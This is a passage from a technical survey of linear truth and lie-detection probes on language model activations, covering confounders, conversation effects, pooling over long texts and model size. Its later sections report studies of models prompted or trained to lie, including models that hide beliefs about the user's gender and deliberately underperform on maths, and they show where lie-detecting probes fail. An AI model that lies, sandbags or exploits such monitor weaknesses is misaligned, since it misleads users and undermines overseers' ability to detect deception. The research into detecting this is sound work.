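For probes trained without premises, random characters shifted the scores about as much as real premises did, which can't be conditional reasoning. Training with premises reduced the errors by a third to a half. On SNLI, declaring the premise incorrect made little difference, although the model had no other evidence about the picture. This may be partly because the wording of SNLI hypotheses partly reveals their labels, so some of the gap between 0.67 and 0.31 probably existed before the model processed any premise.

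Choosing another layer doesn't avoid this sensitivity. Schouten and colleagues found that at every layer where a probe did better than chance, the premises affected its scores. When they shifted Llama2-13b's activations for affirmed premises towards "false", the scores of hypotheses that follow from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points. The premise's position along the direction therefore affects how the model represents later statements.

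Whether a shift in scores counts as a failure can depend on the claim being tested. If the prompt states that Paris is in Japan, a higher score for "Paris is in Asia" follows logically from the prompt, but it is an error if the claim is that the scores track facts.

### Opinions that are more prominent than truth

An early warning that probes may follow someone else's opinion came from work on CCS, the method that finds a direction without labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, gave the proof mentioned earlier that its loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let a probe output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. In the first case the CCS loss is

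$$\big[1-(1-0)\big]^2 + \min\{1,0\}^2 = 0$$

and in the second case it is also 0. A linear probe may be unable to compute some of these properties. Among those it can compute, what it learns depends on which is most prominent in the activations, not on which is truth.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using movie reviews labeled positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

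In a more realistic version, the prompt included a statement that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. CCS and two other methods that use no labels predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, Alice classified the example texts in the prompt correctly, except those about companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, although the prompt did not include her answer. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer.

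These probes don't necessarily represent Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the second version, a probe could check whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word in Alice's opinion. They also report that logistic probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments. But Alice's stated opinions were random, so training on the labels could teach a probe to distinguish the truth from her opinions.

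In *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the test with more natural distractions. On mathematics problems, all their methods became less accurate when some solutions agreed with the user's view, but lost little accuracy when the solutions varied in grammatical tense. On political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning, even though the prompt was about factual accuracy.

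### How a conversation can reverse a direction

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used labels and still found reversals. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a chat model, yes-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They added "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer and trained a logistic probe on the activation at that word to predict whether the answer was factual.

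Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on questions with no earlier text. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the probe ranked false answers above true ones. It may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which answer was true. To rule this out, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, with answers labelled by whether they were factually true, and used the resulting probe in their main experiments.

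They summarise its performance with a margin. For each question, they subtract the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then add up the results:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{true}}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{false}})\big]$$

Here φ is the probe's weighted sum before it is converted into a probability. If a question's true answer scores 2 and its false answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1.5, the question adds −2.5.

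The main experiments replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. During both, the margin on general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin on questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

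| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier text | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was being argued. Following the chakra conversation with a request to review it and a self-critical reply moved the margin much of the way back, but not above zero. Science fiction had far less effect than these conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun left the margin almost unchanged, and one about a conscious model with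 Gemma's name changed it somewhat.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and its knowledge has not changed. This could also explain why the stricter probe failed. Someone playing opposite day knows the right answers and reverses them, whereas the speaker in the chakra conversation seems to believe what it claims. A probe for the speaker's beliefs would stay accurate on opposite day and reverse after the chakra conversation, as the stricter probe did.

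The study used only a few conversations. The consciousness results are also harder to interpret than the chakra results, because the researchers counted denying conscious experience as factual, which is disputed. Layer choice is a smaller concern. The researchers chose the layer partly by its performance during the test conversations, but only on general questions, and the reversal appeared in most layers where factual answers could be decoded.

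The effect of steering can also change with the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues shifted activations just before the answer along a direction that normally makes the model answer "yes". The same shift made the model answer "no" more often after the chakra conversation, but still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation. So the result of testing the use claim in one context may not hold in another.

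### Prompts used to find the direction

The choice of prompts also affects the direction a researcher computes. Noël's 36 pairs of prompts, which gave conflicting trends with model size, all contained the same task texts. Two directions computed from the same pair on different texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. Ying and colleagues showed that ordinary cosines can make similar probes look different, but in Noël's test the scores changed as well.

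Noël estimated how much of the variance relevant to ranking the models came from stable differences between them. The share was 1.8% with one pair of prompts. Unlimited texts would raise it to only 2.1%, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 54%. These figures come from only four models and may differ for truth directions, but it makes sense to compute truth directions under several prompts too and report each result.

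### Fifteen characters who reject the facts

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Maximilian von Klinski and three colleagues tested whether probes follow the model's usual view or the view of a character it is playing. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even if the character believes it, because the user receives the same false information either way. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so their data can't show whether a probe follows the model's usual view or the facts.

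The team wrote prompts for 15 anti-factual personas. Five are types of people who exist today, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five are fictional, including a wizard from Harry Potter, and five are historical, including a medieval physician. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. One researcher checked by hand that the assistant's answers were true and that the characters' answers contradicted them.

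The prompt alone reveals the label in these data, so the team also placed both answers under the persona prompt. For example, after an instruction to play a conspiracy theorist, the reply is that the Moon landing was real in one version and staged in the other. The true answer is out of character, so it is also less likely and goes against the instruction.

To find out which of these properties mislead probes, the researchers built three confounder sets:

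- In the likelihood set, a game awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds of wrong answers, another wrong answer is more probable than the right one in all 100 pairs.
- In the persona-belief set, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her.
- In the compliance set, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The candidate answers are "(13)", which is right but has the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction.

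Truth is always opposed to the named property, so a probe that tracks only this property has an AUROC of 0. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. All the probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data of the probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
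| City and translation statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
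| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Most earlier probes did well when each answer kept its own prompt, but several dropped sharply when both answers shared the persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. On compliance, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and five scored about 0.1 or lower. The exception, trained on "Are you being deceptive?", did not succeed either, because its scores on ordinary persona answers are reversed.

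The model would not have written a truthful answer in character, but this mismatch between prompt and answer is not enough to explain why the probes failed under the persona prompt. To check this, the team placed both answers under the assistant prompt, where the character's answer is the one that doesn't fit. Most probes did better than under the persona prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.991.

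High scores on the likelihood set don't show whether a probe is detecting the facts or what the prompt asserts. In the published example, the prompt states whether the correct answer is "Yes" or "No" just before the model replies, so a probe could score 1.000 by checking whether the reply matches that word.

### A probe trained against these confounders

The new probe is trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and on "forced-opposite" questions. In one of these questions, the prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes" and "No" as replies, with "Yes" labelled true. Of the total probability the model assigns to the two replies, over 99% goes to the wrong one, so the probe gets no help on these questions from how likely a reply is or whether it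 obeys the prompt. The probe uses the activation at the token that ends the reply.

Perfect scores on the confounder sets are expected, as the researchers acknowledge, because they designed the training data to separate truth from such properties. The persona results are a better test, since the probe never trained on these characters. The probe also scored 0.978 with both answers under the assistant prompt, where the true answer is the obedient one. This is evidence that it did not just learn to favour disobedient answers, which are the true ones under the persona prompts.

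The team compared intermediate versions of the probe to see what each change contributed. Switching the plain-text probe to the token at the end of the reply raised its AUROC under the persona prompts from 0.607 to 0.898. Presenting the statements as chat replies did not improve this score. Adding the forced-opposite questions and the element statements raised it from 0.885 to 0.976, and raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. Leaving out the element statements made almost no difference, so the forced-opposite questions accounted for most of this last gain.

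The new probe did worst on fictional characters. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC under the shared persona prompt averaged 0.900 but was 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard. The older probes' results varied widely between models. The probe trained on statements presented as chat replies scored 0.791 on persona belief in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4.

Passing all three confounder tests does not guarantee success with personas either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 when both answers shared the persona prompt. The researchers infer that other confounders remain. One untested explanation is that the model answers the follow-up question in character. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist might well say it lied after calling the Moon landing real.

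### Crossing truth with a confounder

The compliance set only compares true answers that break the format with false answers that follow it. A probe that tracks only format fails this comparison, but so does a probe that tracks truth and gives more weight to format. To tell these two probes apart, we need to test them on all four combinations of truth and format.

Suppose the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right format adds 3 to the score on both probe A and probe B. A true answer adds another 2 on probe A but nothing on probe B.

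| Answer | True? | Right format? | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [13] | Yes | Yes | 5 | 3 |
| (13) | Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
| [11] | No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| (11) | No | No | 0 | 0 |

If we compare only "(13)" with "[11]", both probes have an AUROC of 0. With all four answers, there are four ways to pair a true answer with a false one. Probe A ranks three pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Probe B ranks one pair correctly, one incorrectly and ties on two, so its AUROC is 0.5 if each tie counts as half. The difference is clearest when we compare answers in the same format. Probe A then has an AUROC of 1 and probe B has 0.5, whether that format is right or wrong.

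We can also calculate how much truth and format each contribute to a score s:

$$\text{truth effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{[13]} - s_{[11]}) + (s_{(13)} - s_{(11)})\big]$$

$$\text{format effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{[13]} - s_{(13)}) + (s_{[11]} - s_{(11)})\big]$$

For probe A, the truth effect is ½(2 + 2) = 2 and the format effect is ½(3 + 3) = 3. When truth and format conflict, format has the larger influence on the probe's output. Similarly, the polarity-sensitive direction outweighed the general one in probes that inverted on negated statements.

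A real set needs several hundred sums that the model can solve, with equal numbers of answers in each cell and all four answers to a sum on the same side of the split. Some further precautions help:

- Half of the prompts should ask for square brackets and half for parentheses, so that the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal whether the answer follows the instruction.
- Each number should be right as often as it is wrong. For example, 11 is wrong for 7 + 6 but right for 5 + 6.
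- The tester should record how probable the model finds each answer. Answers in the requested format are probably more likely, so this set separates truth from format but may not separate obedience from likelihood.

The same design works for a character's beliefs. In one prompt, Nora thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and in another she thinks it is 42. Pairing each prompt with both 13 and 42 as candidate answers gives four combinations, in which each answer agrees with Nora once and disagrees once. A probe retrained on all four can't use agreement with Nora as a substitute for truth.

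Testing every combination of truth, likelihood, persona belief and compliance would take 16 conditions. Testing one confounder at a time is easier, but it can miss a probe that fails only when several confounders conflict with the truth at once, as they do when a true answer appears under a prompt to play a persona who believes it is false.

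## Testing with longer texts and larger models

When a probe is tested on longer texts, the tester has to combine many activations into one score because each text contains more claims. Testing a larger model requires a new probe because the model's activations are different. The larger model also usually differs from the smaller one in more than size.

### Turning many activations into one score

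The activation at the last token of a single short statement can hold information about the whole text. What it holds is less clear for a longer text such as "Paris is in France. Oslo is in Peru. Rome is in Italy." The last full stop follows a true sentence about Rome, and the activation there may or may not hold information about the error about Oslo.

To look for errors, it helps to reverse the sign of the probe, so that its score f is high where the text seems false. For a text with T tokens, the usual choices are

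$$\text{last token: } f_T \qquad \text{average: } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_{t} f_t$$

Combining the scores of several tokens is called pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which studies environmental, social and governance topics rather than truth, notes that averaging dilutes a signal found in only a few tokens, while taking the maximum is sensitive to outliers. One compromise is to average the scores within every window of a fixed number of tokens and take the highest average, a method listed in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). A single odd token then matters less, and the rest of the text doesn't dilute the signal from a false sentence.

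Suppose a probe gives each sentence one score. The scores of true sentences are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, those of false sentences have mean 3 and the same spread, and all scores are independent. A false sentence then scores higher than a true one with probability Φ(3/√2) = 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now compare passages of n true sentences with passages of the same length that contain one false sentence. The false sentence raises the average by 3/n, and the average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the separation is 3/√n standard deviations:

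$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{average}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2n}}\right)$$

The AUROC of the maximum can be calculated numerically under the same assumptions.

| Sentences in the passage | AUROC, average | AUROC, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 36 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The probe classifies individual sentences equally well in all three rows, so the fall to 0.64 is not evidence about the model. The maximum does better than the average here because only one sentence is false. If all nine were false, the average would still differ by 3, its standard deviation would shrink to 1/3, and the separation would be almost perfect.

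The maximum has a different problem, which is that a fixed threshold gives more false alarms on longer passages. If each true sentence has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a passage of 100 true sentences has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of at least one. To keep the rate at 1% per passage, the tester could allow only about 0.01% per sentence. In the example above, that raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72 and cuts the share of false sentences that the probe catches from 75% to 24%.

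The scores of real sentences in one passage are not independent, because the sentences share a subject and a style. Averaging can't remove noise that all the sentences share, so AUROC may fall faster than in the table. But false alarms will cluster in some passages, so fewer than 63% of the passages will have one.

The threshold also has to be set using the same kind of score it will be compared with. *Did you lie?* found a mismatch in the released code of the Apollo probe, a lie detector that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The probe averages its token scores over each reply, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all replies. When the threshold was set on the reply averages instead, the share of lies the probe caught in a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

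### Experiments with short and long answers

Pooling activations across tokens can hurt even on short answers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared the options on TruthfulQA answers in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Using only the last token gave AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.969. Averaging the activations and recomputing the direction lowered them by 0.007 to 0.016, and taking the maximum lowered them by 0.051 to 0.101. The maximum used a direction computed only from last tokens, so the loss shows that this direction doesn't suit the other tokens. Taking the maximum might have worked better with a direction computed from all tokens.

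There is much less evidence about long passages than about single statements, and most of it concerns invented details in a model's own answers. For example, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Features as Rewards* (2026) train probes to flag invented entities, such as people or places. The two studies below provide more evidence about length, but neither takes a probe trained on plain statements, such as Marks and Tegmark's, and applies it unchanged to a long passage.

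Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, had three models answer LongFact prompts, which ask for detailed factual answers, in at most 256 or 1,024 tokens. They trained detectors to predict whether another model, GPT-5 mini, would judge an answer factual, and reported the detectors' performance as AUROCs.

| Detector | 8B, 256 | 8B, 1,024 | 12B, 256 | 12B, 1,024 | 70B, 256 | 70B, 1,024 |
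|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.648 | 0.748 | 0.619 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.720 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.624 | 0.742 | 0.608 | 0.631 | 0.625 | 0.707 |
| Averaged features | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.781 | 0.861 | 0.750 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.788 |

The pooled detectors scored highest in every column. On short answers, the same last-token probe had scored between 0.766 and 0.934. Taking the maximum scored about 2 points higher than averaging on short answers and up to 12 points higher on long ones, as we would expect if averaging dilutes the signal. But the gap didn't grow steadily with length. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.3 points at the shorter limit and 1.0 at the longer one.

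The bottom row shows the results for a small network that computes 256 features for each token, takes the highest value of each feature across the answer, and adds up these values with learned weights. This is different from taking the maximum of a linear probe's scores. The network's success shows that the activations contain information about errors, but not that they contain a truth direction.

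The higher scores at 1,024 tokens don't show that longer answers are easier to judge, either. Fujikawa and Sato point out that the two settings also differ in their prompts and in the share of bad answers. At the longer limit, the training data included only 69 answers labelled as hallucinated from the 12-billion-parameter model and 35 from the 70-billion-parameter model, which is surprisingly few for answers averaging over 900 tokens. GPT-5 mini judged each answer from memory, so it may have missed small errors. The researchers also discarded answers that it first called wrong and then accepted on a second check.

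A better approach for long texts is to label the individual details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for every name, date and citation in a model's answers and label each as supported or not. They trained linear probes on individual tokens and scored each entity by the highest probe score among its tokens. On LongFact answers, AUROC was 0.854 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.867 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with at most 0.760 for measures based on the models' output. The labels are noisy, though. In a test with 904 errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

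They also compared probes trained on short trivia answers with probes trained on long ones. On long answers, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones, no matter how much short-answer data they had. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. The direction learned from short answers therefore works partly on long ones, but a probe's score on short answers overstates how well it will do on long ones. Length may not be the only cause, because each trivia answer contains one key entity, while long answers contain many kinds of entity.

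With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probes caught 59% of unsupported ones in the smaller model and 65% in the larger. If false alarms were independent, an answer with 30 supported entities would have a 96% chance of at least one false alarm. Obeso and colleagues consider even their best probes, which also modify the model, too unreliable for practical use.

### A passage test that isolates length

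To change only the length, we can build passages from statements that a probe already classifies well. Each passage has 1, 9 or 36 statements on one subject. Half of the passages are entirely true, and the rest contain one false statement at a random position. We then measure three things:

- how well the unchanged probe separates true from false statements at their own full stops
- how well its average and its maximum separate the two kinds of passage
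- how well a probe retrained on the last full stop separates them.

If the AUROC for individual statements stays at 0.98 while the average drops to 0.76, pooling explains the whole loss. If it instead falls as passages get longer, the surrounding text is changing the activations, as in the conversations of Lampinen and colleagues. The retrained probe shows whether the model carries information about an early error to the end of the passage. Its results should be separated by the position of the false statement, because a probe that detects only errors in the last sentence would look partly successful.

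### Prompted lies in 31 models

Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions aligned only in their largest model, while Haller and colleagues reported steeper losses from rewording at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Both compared only a few sizes. The largest comparison so far is *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, with 31 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of 2 to 1,000 billion parameters. It tests four lie detectors, of which only the first two below use activations:

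- The Apollo probe learns from true and false statements after instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its score is the average over the tokens of a reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation at the model's yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?"
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions that have nothing to do with the reply.
- The judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation, including any written reasoning, but not the instruction to lie.

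The researchers used validation data to choose between linear classifiers and a small neural network for the two activation probes, so the probes are not always linear. The test questions are trivia that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answers each question once after one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once after one of 64 that encourage lying.

All four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Capability is not the same as size, though. On this index, Llama 3.3 70B scores 14 and Qwen 3.5 4B scores 27. The paper's results for individual models allow a comparison by size within a family (leaving out models that use only part of their parameters for each token):

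| Model | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Among the Qwen 3 models, both probes improve up to 14 billion parameters and then get worse. Among the Gemma 4 models, the Apollo probe does best on the largest model, while the Did-You-Lie probe does worst on it. A model's generation seems to matter at least as much as its size. Going from Qwen 3 4B to Qwen 3.5 4B raises the Apollo probe's accuracy by 0.25, more than any step up in size in the table.

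Better detection in more capable models also doesn't necessarily mean that they represent truth better. A probe could be detecting the instruction to lie, as Kumar's probes did, and more capable models may encode that instruction more distinctly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* avoids this problem by pairing a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same query. It covers Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion, and also reports that larger models yield stronger detectors.

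### Models trained to lie

*Did you lie?* tests detectors on models that have learned to lie in training and do so without being told to. It uses 13 models made from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which cover seven hidden behaviours. For example, one model treats the user as a woman and another treats the user as a man, but both deny knowing the user's gender. A third deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English.

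A model that says something false is lying only if it believes otherwise, so the researchers checked whether their models did. They kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief. Because this also trained the reasoning, they tested these three behaviours on new tasks that never asked about the belief. When a translation depended on the user's gender, for instance, Qwen 3.5 acted on its hidden belief in 60% of cases and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. On 94% of new questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

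| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The paper acknowledges that this comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning reveals the belief.

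The paper describes the Did-You-Lie probe as retaining the most signal of the other three. That is true by balanced accuracy, but the two activation probes have the same AUROC of 0.75, so they rank trained lies equally well. The Apollo probe looks close to useless mainly because its threshold, which was set on ordinary replies, is in the wrong place.

The losses probably have different causes. When the researchers produced the two gender behaviours with prompts instead of training, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so training seems to have caused its loss. The Apollo probe scored only 0.68 on the prompted versions. It had learned from statements about the world, while a denial such as "I don't know your gender" is a statement about the model itself, so its loss is closer to a failure to transfer to a new subject. This check doesn't cover the other five behaviours.

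The researchers retrained every detector on each of the 13 models, so a probe that no longer fits a fine-tuned model can't explain the results. But all 13 come from 27-billion-parameter models, so it is unknown whether trained lies are easier or harder to detect in larger ones.

### Harmful and safe statements in 16 models

A study of smaller models had similar results to those on prompted lies, although it did not test factual truth. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied CCS, the method that needs no labels, to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Each pair has a harmful and a safe statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields." In another dataset, the two statements differ only by a "not", which appears about equally often in harmful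 and safe statements.

They measure how often a probe accepts or rejects both statements of a pair. If p(s) and p(h) are its scores for the safe and the harmful statement with "Yes" added, and q(s) and q(h) are the scores with "No" added, the contradiction index is

$$\text{CI} = p(s)\,p(h) + q(s)\,q(h)$$

Scores of 0.92 and 0.14 with "Yes", and 0.08 and 0.86 with "No", give an index of 0.20. If the probe accepted both statements, with scores of 0.85 and 0.88, the index would be 0.77.

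In models with at least 2 billion parameters, CCS separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers across the two datasets. In smaller models, it reached that accuracy in only 1.6% of layers. Replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the larger models' contradiction index by 0.322 on average, compared with 0.073 for switching between the two kinds of pair. The separation in these models therefore depends on the meaning of "not", rather than only on the presence of an extra word.

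The two groups differ in more than size. The small models include DeBERTa and GPT-2, which are much older than the large Llama 3 and Gemma models and partly of a different design. Some models in both groups had extra training on harmful language or instructions, which also improved the results. Being harmful is also different from being false, so a probe could separate these pairs by tone. The study is evidence that CCS can detect harmfulness more easily in newer and larger models, but it isn't evidence about a truth direction.

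### Comparing sizes fairly

To attribute a difference to size, we need models of at least three sizes from the same family and generation, with the same kind of post-training. They should also run at the same numerical precision, unlike those of Fujikawa and Sato, who compressed only their largest model to 4 bits per parameter.

All models should process the same statements. If each model writes its own answers, the larger model's test is also harder, because its remaining errors tend to be less obvious. Obeso and colleagues tested probes from five models on one another's answers, and all the probes did better on answers from smaller models. Mixing answers from several models in one test set can also inflate a detector's score. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a text-only detector of deliberate underperformance. It caught 89% of cases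 in a mixed set but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote a text.

Larger models have also learned more facts. Suppose every fact appears in one true and one false statement, and a probe ranks the pair correctly 95% of the time if the model has learned the fact and 50% if it hasn't. A small model that has learned 60% of the facts scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and a large one that has learned 90% scores 0.91. The two encode the truth of learned facts equally well, so the comparison should use facts that both have learned. These will be the easier ones, so it makes sense to also report each model's score on all the facts it has learned.

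Comparisons between models should match layers by relative depth. In the TruthfulQA results of *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a probe at layer 12 scored 0.958 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.894 in Gemma 3 12B, which makes the larger model look worse. But layer 12 is three eighths of the way through Llama's 32 layers and only a quarter of the way through Gemma's 48. At 44% of the depth in each model, the scores are 0.960 for Llama and 0.968 for Gemma. Matching by depth is an approximation, so a curve over all layers is more informative than one pair of scores.

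The probes need equal numbers of training statements, but that may not be enough for a fair comparison. Activations have 8,192 dimensions in Llama's 70-billion-parameter models and 4,096 in the 8-billion ones, so the larger model's probe has twice as many weights to fit. Training on 200, 1,000 and 5,000 statements shows whether that probe is still improving at 5,000. Another option is to reduce both sets of activations to the same number of dimensions, fitting the reduction only on source data.

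Finally, each comparison needs several repetitions with different random samples of training statements, because single results can be erratic. In *Did you lie?*, changing the follow-up question from one about lying to one about honesty lowered the Did-You-Lie probe's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.73 on DeepSeek-V3.2 but raised it from 0.82 to 0.85 on Qwen 3.5 4B. If a change in wording can change the probe's accuracy on one model by 0.14, a gap of 0.05 between two model sizes is weak evidence that size matters.

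### Closed models

Outsiders can't run these tests on closed models, because probes need activations and developers provide only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. Those outputs are enough for a judge that reads the model's answers, and perhaps for the unrelated-questions classifier. Developers can probe their own models, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which is about harmful content. According to *Did you lie?*, a 2025 study on Anthropic's alignment blog found that probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Others can check such results only if the developer gives them access.

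An outsider could instead feed a closed model's answers into an open model and probe the open model. This may well find errors, since the probes of Obeso and colleagues usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on answers from another model. But it measures how the open model represents the text, so it can't test whether the closed model represents truth, or whether the closed model's answer contradicted its own representation of the truth.

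## Finding out why the signal weakened

A probe that did well on its source set can do badly on a target set for reasons that have little to do with how the model represents truth. The table lists the likely causes in a sensible order for checking them. Problems with the data come first because they distort every later result. The threshold and the sign come next because the tester can check them with existing scores, while most later checks need new probes.

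| Check | Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Transferred and retrained probes both drop, and people disagree with some labels | Wrong or unclear labels | Relabel a random sample without seeing the scores |
| Knowledge | Both probes do badly on facts that the model gets wrong when asked | The model doesn't know the facts | Score known facts separately |
| Threshold | Accuracy falls but AUROC doesn't | All scores moved up or down | Choose a new cut-off on separate target statements |
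| Sign | AUROC is well below 0.5, overall or for one group of statements | Swapped labels in the code, or a confounder opposed to truth | Check the code, then cross truth with the suspected confounder |
| Layer and token | Both probes do better at another layer or token | Poor choice of layer or token | Retrain on source data at the better position |
| Transfer | The transferred probe scores low and the retrained one high | The source direction doesn't suit the target | Train on several other domains and leave the target out |
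| Dimensions | A linear probe scores low and a more flexible one high | The signal is spread over several dimensions | Compare probes limited to 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions |
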